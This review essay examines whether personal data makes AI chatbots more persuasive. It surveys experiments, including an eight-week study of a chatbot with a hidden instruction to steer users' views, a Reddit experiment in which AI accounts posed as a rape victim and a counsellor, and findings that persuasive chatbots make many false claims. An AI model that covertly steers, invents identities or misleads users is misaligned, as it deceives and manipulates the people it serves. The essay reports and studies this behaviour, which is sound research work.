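A chatbot might persuade a nurse to take an extra shift without the nurse's profile making any difference, because the same arguments might have worked on anyone. To measure the effect of the profile, researchers have to test the same chatbot on similar people with and without the personal data. Many experiments instead compare a personalised chatbot with a human, an advertisement or no message at all. These comparisons can show that chatbots persuade people, but they can't isolate the effect of personal data.

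### When tailoring can help

Suppose a hospital has two messages for its nurses, one about pay and one about the colleagues who will have to cover the ward. The effect of message $m$ on person $i$, in points on a 0–100 scale of willingness to take the shift, is

$$\text{effect}_{im} = a_m + b_i + c_{im}$$

Here $a_m$ is the message's average effect across people, $b_i$ is how much more or less than average this person responds to messages in general, and $c_{im}$ is the fit between this person and this message. The table shows two invented cases with the same averages for each message and each nurse, but only the second case has any fit between nurse and message.

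| | No fit: pay | No fit: colleagues | With fit: pay | With fit: colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in debt | 8 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Nurse with savings | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Without fit, the message about colleagues works better on both nurses, so even a hospital that knew everything about them would send both the same message. The average effect would be 8 points. With fit, the hospital can send the message about pay to the nurse in debt and the message about colleagues to the nurse with savings. The average effect is then 10 points, so tailoring adds 2 points.

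In the second case, tailoring helps because fit raises or lowers each message's effect by 3 points. If fit changed the effects by only 1 point, the nurse in debt would respond equally to both messages, and tailoring would gain nothing. The hospital also has to know which nurse is which. If it mixed them up a third of the time, the gain would disappear, and if it made more mistakes than that, sending everyone the message about colleagues would work better. A persuader who guesses income from photos could easily make that many mistakes.

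The hospital can also use personal data to learn $b_i$ and decide whom to contact. If it has time for only one conversation, it should talk to the nurse in debt in either case. Choosing whom to contact in this way saves effort but doesn't make any message more persuasive.

An experiment may find little benefit from personal data for several reasons. People may respond to messages in much the same way, the data may not reveal how they differ, or the model may fail to use those differences.

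### Experiments that favour personalisation

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit a reader's psychological profile, such as their personality or political ideology. Across four studies, made up of seven smaller ones with 1,788 people in total, these messages influenced readers significantly more than non-personalised ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found that political advertisements were more persuasive when matched to the reader's personality, though a later paper describes the benefit as slight. In both cases, people read a finished text and could not reply.

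In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate propositions such as "Students should wear school uniforms". Each was assigned a side and debated live against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which took about ten minutes.

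The table shows how much each kind of opponent raised or lowered the odds that a person ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
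| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

GPT-4 clearly beat the human baseline when it had personal data and did not clearly beat it otherwise. The two intervals for GPT-4 overlap a great deal, so this does not by itself show that the data made the difference. That requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data, and the original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04).

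That was a calculation error, which the researchers corrected in September 2026. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the advantage of personal data at 49% higher odds, with an interval from −3% to +128% and a P value of 0.07. The interval includes both no effect and more than a doubling of the odds, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all. The researchers now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 an additional advantage. The 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues), gives the same P value of 0.04, probably because of the same mistake.

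The debate format makes the results harder to apply to ordinary chats. Participants had to argue for a randomly assigned side, and people who argue for a position often come to believe it more. In every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with personal data, opinions moved on average towards the person's own assigned side. In the working paper, opinions moved 0.22 points towards that side after debates between two humans, and 0.14 points towards the opponent's side after debates with the personalised GPT-4. So part of GPT-4's effect was to counteract this self-persuasion.

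GPT-4 also had little room to tailor its messages, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences in each of three stages. It used pronouns, emotional words and analytical language about as much with personal data as without it. If the data helped, it probably affected which arguments GPT-4 chose more than how it phrased them. The humans who received the same data had only three or four minutes per stage to read it, think of an argument and type, which may be why it did not help them.

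### Experiments that found little

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to people's self-reported demographics and politics. Both the tailored and generic messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones had no detectable advantage. Using more attributes, or different ones, did not change this.

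They suggest that the best case for a policy may rest on points that appeal to nearly everyone, so tailoring it to the reader would add little. They also suggest that GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what narrow demographic groups believe, in which case it might write messages based on stereotypes that don't fit the individual reader.

Teeny and Matz, who had both worked on the studies that favoured personalisation, responded with a letter warning against treating this result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find advantages that theirs had not. The two sides disagree less than their results suggest. They also studied different kinds of personal data, and personality traits may be better than age or ethnicity at predicting which appeal will work.

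Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring with conversation. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
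- a single message tailored to what the person had said about themselves at the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encourages people to find their own reasons to change

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order. Instead, all four methods changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the single generic message. The messages also shifted support towards candidates who held matching views. As the researchers intended, the arguments were similar in content across the four methods. This makes the comparison fair, but it may also mean that the tailored message contained little that the generic one lacked.

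Each experiment was large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. Halving the difference a study can detect takes about four times as many participants, so detecting a difference of half a point would have taken about 16 times as many. Both experiments could therefore have missed an advantage of that size.

### The test on 76,977 people

Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure a difference that small. In three studies, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

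The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest added the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt. The other two combined this information with nine demographic and political details, either to train the chatbot or to help a reward model choose its replies. Without personal data, the chatbots moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personal data added an average of 0.43 points across all methods and studies (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), making the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. No single method added more than 1 point.

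Other changes made much more difference:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Having a reward model choose the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

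The two versions in the last row are thought to be the same size and to differ only in the extra training that OpenAI gave them. This update to a general-purpose chatbot increased persuasion by about eight times as much as personal data did.

#### Why facts worked better than fitting

The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. Instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that try to adapt to the listener did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws on personal experiences and sympathetic listening.

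Strategies that led the model to make more factual claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. This may explain why personal data added so little. If people mostly respond to information that is new to them, and it moves them in the same direction, then the same messages will work best on nearly everyone. In the equation above, $a_m$ would be large and $c_{im}$ small. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that their results support theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages.

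That is reasonable for the average person, but the average would also be 0.43 if the personal data moved one person in a hundred 43 points further and affected nobody else. The earlier experiment on training with user ratings showed that a chatbot can learn to manipulate a 2% minority while treating everyone else well, and such a group could easily go unnoticed in an average. The result also depends on how well these models used the data, so it would not show any gains from personalisation that no model managed to achieve.

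#### The cost in accuracy

Many of the claims the chatbots used to persuade people were wrong. Across all conversations, 81% were accurate, according to a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

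The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbot more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to use information. The false claims more likely appear because a model asked for more and more facts runs out of true ones. The chatbot still misinformed people, and it didn't need a profile of them to do so.

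The researchers also estimated the persuasive effect of the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data. It was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed, and about 30% of the chatbot's claims were inaccurate. A month after the first study, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

All these results come from paid volunteers who discussed British politics with models from May 2025 or earlier. The volunteers could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so they were willing to listen.

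### Where "65 per cent" and "four times" come from

According to Lachman, personalised AI content has a supposed advantage of 65 per cent over both human writers and generic AI, and of "four times" over political advertising. Neither figure is consistent with a benefit of 5 per cent.

The first figure probably comes from the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. Their 81.2% increase in odds corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.812, and they restate it as a chance of winning:

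$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

If we compare one person who debated the personalised GPT-4 with another who debated a human, and exclude pairs in which both opponents were equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. This figure measures how often GPT-4 was more persuasive, not how much more persuasive it was. Two equally good debaters would each win 50% of the time, so GPT-4's advantage was about 14 percentage points.

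How much more often people change their minds depends on how often they would have done so anyway. Suppose "success" means that someone ends the debate above the neutral point, on the opponent's side. With an odds ratio of 1.812, the success rates would be:

| Human opponent | Personalised GPT-4 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 68% |
| 30% | 44% | 46% |
| 50% | 64% | 29% |

A 65% increase is possible only if about 12% of people would have ended up on a human opponent's side. Lachman's claim also covers non-personalised AI, which the study compared separately. The corrected figures give non-personalised AI a 60% chance of winning, with an interval from 49% to 69%, so the two sides may have been equally persuasive. Lachman does not name the study, and its figure of 64.4 rounds to 64 rather than 65, so this is probably, but not certainly, the study behind the claim.

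The second figure almost certainly comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in tests from the 2016 and 2020 elections.

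An advertisement's effect was therefore about 1 point. The chatbot's effect was four times as large, but the conversation took about twelve times as long as a 30-second television advertisement, which is a common length. The comparison also combines experiments from different elections and uses the chatbot's effect on people who initially disagreed with it, whose views could shift the most.

#### What happened without the personal data

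Lin and colleagues did use personal data. In the Canadian and Polish versions of the experiment, for which they published the instructions, the model received information that people had supplied minutes earlier: their preferred candidate, how strongly they preferred that candidate, how likely they were to vote, the issue they cared about most, and their written reasons for caring about it.

The Polish experiment tested how much this information mattered. Before the 2025 presidential election, 2,118 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The table shows the gap between the two groups' preferences afterwards, adjusted for their preferences beforehand.

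| Version of the chatbot | Gap between the groups, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Personalised, with facts | 9.9 |
| Not personalised | 8.4 |
| Personalised, without advice on how to persuade | 8.1 |
| Personalised, without facts or reasoning | 2.2 |

Removing facts and reasoning took away most of the chatbot's effect. Without personalisation, the chatbot kept most of its effect. The estimated reduction was 1.6 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9, so the experiment does not show whether personalisation helped. The version without personalisation was also more restricted than the generic chatbots in the British study, which could still respond to what people typed. It could briefly acknowledge each message but otherwise had to ignore people's concerns.

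The results for turnout are less consistent. The chatbot for Trzaskowski made his supporters 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote, and this gain disappeared without personalisation. The chatbot for Nawrocki did better among his supporters without personalisation, though that difference could be due to chance. If personalisation helps mobilise voters, it should probably have helped both camps.

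Some of the tailoring was also clumsy. One message quoted the reader's survey answer back to them, which a campaign volunteer would know not to do. It read, in translation, "Your 89/100 chance of voting shows that you understand" how important the choice is.

Lachman's "four times" therefore fairly summarises one comparison between a chatbot and advertising, but it does not measure how much personal data adds. The Polish results suggest that most of the chatbot's advantage came from its facts and arguments.

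### What the models knew about people

Lachman warns about systems that draw on social media posts, photos and hundreds of past conversations. The models in these experiments knew far less:

| Study | Personal data supplied | Personalised compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological traits or political ideology | More influential |
| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* | Personality | Slightly more persuasive |
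| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | No difference detected |
| Argyle and colleagues | Survey answers about traits and beliefs | No difference detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Odds 49% higher, but possibly no effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | 0.43 points more |
| Lin and colleagues (Poland) | Candidate preference, likelihood of voting, main issue and reasons | 1.6 points more, but possibly no effect |

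Most of this information was brief, and people supplied it themselves, so it was probably accurate. Years of chats could reveal much more, such as which arguments the nurse has already rejected and which worries keep coming back. Inferences from posts and photos would also introduce errors that these experiments avoided. The table doesn't show whether a real profile would add more or less than 0.43 points.

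The choice of topic may matter as much as the amount of data. Nearly all of the conversations were about public questions, such as immigration or whom to elect, where the main arguments are the same for everyone. But the nurse's reasons for working or refusing on Saturday depend on personal facts, such as whether the nurse needs the extra pay for bills or has been sleeping badly. A generic message can't confidently mention either. In the game described earlier, where success depended on what the other person wanted, o3 did much better when it could see those preferences, though in only a few dozen games. Personal data may therefore add much more to persuasion about personal decisions than about politics. A proper test would randomly vary whether a chatbot has a rich profile of the people it advises on their own choices.

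### The Reddit experiment

One experiment did use people's posting histories, without their knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people award a delta to comments that change their mind. For the personalised comments, a language model first read the poster's Reddit history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, which caused an outcry.

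According to the researchers' draft paper, personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. With at most about 600 comments in each group, chance alone would often produce a larger gap. A model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments earned a delta 9% of the time, and human commenters about 3%. Press coverage concentrated on the finding that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people, which does not show how much personal data adds.

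The comparison with humans has other weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and the human average includes people who quickly typed a sentence on their phones. The AI accounts could also invent life stories to suit their arguments, which an honest commenter could not do, so some of their success may have come from lying. A delta is given publicly in a forum that rewards open-mindedness, and it does not show that the person still held the new view a week later. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish the paper, so outsiders lack the data they would need to check it.

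Nobody asked the posters whether the model's guesses about them were right. If the model often got their age or politics wrong, the personalised comments would have done no better than generic ones, even if accurate personalisation makes comments more persuasive.

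## Whether influence lasts, builds up and changes behaviour

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions within minutes of a single conversation. The nurse may use the same assistant every day for years, which would give a company thousands of chances to nudge the nurse's views. The nudges might add up without the nurse noticing, or each might fade before the next.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

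Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group of 1,422 got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade them. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and one of these, with 632 people, also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Everyone knew the study might expose them to persuasion.

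The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs or money. The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing position. When a conversation touched on a subject such as taxes or automation, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was to say nothing about the policy. A second model looked for insertions that seemed forced, and the software deleted those that came in a reply's closing paragraph.

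Conversations rarely gave the chatbot an opening to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested questions about the economy, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Ordinary use would probably have produced fewer openings, since the researchers also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

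The hidden persuasion moved opinions 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The hidden effect showed no sign of growing in weekly surveys during the eight weeks.

The paper states the gap between these two effects in several ways:

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation | Ratio |
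|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 | About 10 |
| The same questions, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 | About 10 |
| One question recoded as yes or no, in percentage points | 1 | 21 | 21 |

The first two rows give the same result in different units. The third uses only the question about paying every adult $1,500 a month and treats neutral people as opponents, so it misses a move from strong to mild opposition but counts a small step from neutral to mild support as a changed vote. The 1-point effect is also too uncertain to divide by, because its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. "About ten times" is the better summary, though it is also imprecise, since the ratio would be about five if the true hidden effect were at the top of its interval.

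### Low exposure, weak arguments or resistance

Low exposure explains part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}$$

This is twice the overall effect, but still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

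Weak arguments probably explain much of the rest. A typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income had about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one. When the same models could argue at length in a separate test, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

A hidden instruction also had a larger effect when people were already discussing the topic. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. A hidden instruction to stress social media's benefits for mental health moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an instruction to be balanced. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from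 zero.

Fading may have weakened the basic income effect too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, whereas someone in the hidden-persuasion group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation where basic income could be brought up in the 24 hours before the final survey, the hidden effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. However, these people selected themselves through their choice of topics.

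More exposure to persuasion did not clearly change opinions more. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings for persuasion they would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase in persuasion from extra exposure.

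Resistance is the least convincing explanation. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. But people found the open conversation far more biased and were still far more persuaded by it.

The experiment cannot show whether personal data helped, because the chatbot could receive it in all three groups. Participants who already used another assistant could import a document with their preferences and history. The hidden instruction used only one personal fact, the person's position on basic income, to determine which side the chatbot took.

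The shortage of chances to influence the user would also protect the nurse less than it protected these voters. A company promoting a policy has to wait for the subject to come up, but when the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take a shift, the whole conversation is about the shift the hospital wants to fill.

### Beating expert persuaders without a profile

One conversation can have a large effect even when the chatbot and the person are strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across four experiments, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

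The first three experiments were about British policy. In the first two, AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 0–100 scale, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and reviewed their performance with a coaching tool, AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did. In the third experiment, AI moved opinions 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

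AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It sent 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were barely more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The rules also slowed the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

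Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Together with AI's results, this shows that a persuader can change a stranger's opinion considerably without an intimate profile. These persuaders had no such profiles, so the results don't show whether having one would help. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI's advantage over human strangers may not hold against friends or doctors whom people already trust.

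Most of the effect had worn off when 2,782 people rated the same policies again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The decline is unsurprising, since GPT-4o had lost more than half of its effect after one month in the earlier British study. Further conversations might renew the effect, but the researchers did not test this.

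### Donations and signatures

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The increase over the control group was therefore just over three times as large with Claude. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 to divide, and neither effect was detectable.

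Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a persuasive conversation with AI made people more likely to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, it raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the model to focus on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine several techniques, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for acting. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they had only 15 combinations of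 model and instruction in one experiment and eight strategies in the other. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which would make a correlation hard to detect.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If the nurse is already tempted by the money, a chatbot may therefore be able to get the nurse to agree without changing the nurse's mind. The estimate that personal data adds about half a point also comes from opinion ratings, so it may be a poor guide to how much the data would change behaviour.

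### Trust as a separate route to influence

An assistant the nurse has used for years may also be more persuasive because it has often been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an adviser's track record affects whether people follow its later advice. People answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

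| Adviser | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, experiment 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5, experiment 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4.5, experiment 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, experiment 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| GPT-5, experiment 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
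| Human, experiment 4 | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

A model's track record affected how persuasive it was only when people learned the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. When people did get feedback, a good record also made false advice more persuasive. In experiment 3, the final piece of advice was always false and contradicted the correct answer the person was most sure of. Two-thirds of people still accepted it from a model that had been right every time before.

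A good record may protect trust more than it builds it. In experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any record. The gap between 90% with a perfect record and 55% when the model was sometimes wrong therefore comes largely from people losing trust in the less accurate model. A fairer comparison, which accounts for how often the advice was true, suggests that a perfect record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90%, but Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

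Human advisers were only a little more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, perhaps because they explained even correct answers badly. In 35% of the conversations where they argued for a correct answer, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of such conversations.

A chatbot can use personal data to choose what to say, while trust affects how much weight the nurse gives to whatever it says. In the earlier equation for a message's effect, personal data helps the chatbot find a message with a high $c_{im}$, the fit between message and person. Trust raises $b_i$, the person's general responsiveness, for messages from that chatbot.

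People can come to trust an adviser that knows nothing about them. In experiment 3, some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer and wasn't tailored to them. When they got feedback, 25% followed the final hint if the earlier hints had been right, compared with 6% if the earlier hints had been wrong.

Daily use seems to have a similar effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal data. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful, and personalisation made no clear difference to these increases. They also became more willing to follow its advice. Everyone used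 a chatbot, so some of the change may come from growing used to the tasks and questions. By contrast, in a month-long trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), companion-style AI lifted people's mood less as they kept using it.

Trust can still lead people to share more data. In the five-day study, people disclosed more about themselves over time, and disclosure rose fastest with the chatbot that remembered them. But deleting every stored memory might not reduce the nurse's trust in the chatbot's advice, even though the chatbot would lose the facts about the divorce and the burnout.

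### The experiment nobody has run

The nurse's situation combines a long history with the assistant, a hospital whose interests conflict with the nurse's, and a decision with real consequences. Each of the recent experiments lacks at least one of these.

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians debated a single topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. After each session, they said how far their opinion had changed and how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. The study had no comparison group that discussed a neutral topic, so it cannot show how much of any change the debates caused.

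| Study | History with the chatbot | What the chatbot tried to do | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 12 weeks, plus imported preferences for some | Argue against the person's view | Survey answers |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Give relationship advice | Mostly survey answers |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Four weekly sessions | Debate one topic | Survey answers and imaginary money |
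| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | One conversation | Get a signature | Whether to sign a real petition |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (donations) | One conversation | Get a donation | How much of £1 to give |
| Jones and colleagues | Five short chats in one session | Argue for an assigned answer, often a false one | Quiz answers |

A more realistic study could recruit people who have used the same assistant for a year and are about to make a real purchase, such as a phone contract. If participants consented to some hidden steering, researchers could randomly vary whether the assistant has access to its history with the person and whether they instruct it to recommend a slightly worse contract. They could refund the difference to anyone who chose that contract. The stakes would have to stay about that low, because it would be unethical to steer people into seriously harmful choices,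 such as pushing an exhausted nurse to take extra shifts.

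## Controls over personal data, and warnings to users

The nurse can keep personal facts from a persuader at five points: before posting them, before typing them to a chatbot, when the chatbot saves them, when it recalls them, and when a company uses them to choose advertisements. Withholding facts removes only the part of a chatbot's influence that depends on them. That part was about 5% in the large British experiment on politics, though it may be larger when the nurse is deciding whether to work on Saturday. People also have reasons unrelated to persuasion to keep information about their health and finances private.

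### Photos altered to hinder a model

The nurse's photo of dinner with one plate suggests that the nurse lives alone. Blurring the table would hide the clue but spoil the picture. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, instead make tiny changes all over the image, which people barely notice but which disrupt a model. Their software starts with the original photo $I$ and adjusts it step by step to find a version $I'$ that solves

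$$\min_{I'} \; \lambda_p L_{\text{private}}(I') + \lambda_u L_{\text{ordinary}}(I') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I' - I\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$L_{\text{private}}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to answer private questions with words such as "Unknown". $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ falls as the model becomes less likely to give such answers to harmless questions. This second aim is included because social networks use such models to tag and recommend photos. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each aim counts, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any colour value in the image.

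The researchers tested this on 522 everyday photos and three openly available models. The models answered 77–94% of private questions about the original photos but only 14–25% about the altered ones. The share of ordinary questions they answered fell by 2–5 percentage points. An older method, which masks or replaces the sensitive parts of a photo, did worse on both measures. Models still answered 61–70% of the private questions, and the share of ordinary questions they answered fell to 78–85%.

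These figures count how often a model answered, whether or not it was right, so they don't show how many correct inferences the method prevented. The software computes its changes from the inner workings of a particular model, so a photo protected against one of these small models may not be protected against the one a persuader uses. The nurse also can't update copies that others have already saved.

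### Questions reworded before sending

Users can stop posting photos, but they can't get advice from a chatbot without typing something. Attribution Shield, a tool built by Dash and colleagues, uses a language model to predict the note that ChatGPT would save from a message. It then warns the user and suggests a version that reveals less about them. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

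The researchers adapted open models to these tasks with examples from only five users. They retrained one version on the examples and put ten of them in the prompt of another. They tested both on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o rated the new wording less personal than the original in 94.4% of cases for the retrained version and in all cases for the prompted one.

A reworded question can reveal less about the nurse and still reveal the divorce, and the test did not check whether ChatGPT would have saved a memory from the new wording. Dash and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the rewording as preventing attribution.

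Rewording the questions made the answers only modestly less useful in this test. Two of the researchers judged that the reworded questions got equally useful answers in 87% of cases for the retrained version and 91% for the prompted one. The loss would probably be greater for the nurse. Advice on quitting cannabis is much the same for everyone, but the right answer about Saturday depends on the nurse's bad sleep and unpaid bills, and without those details a chatbot can only give general advice for nurses.

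### Temporary chats

The nurse could instead describe the situation fully in a temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat stays out of the user's history and creates no memories, and OpenAI does not train its models on it. The company may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the nurse saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and ChatGPT may draw on it later.

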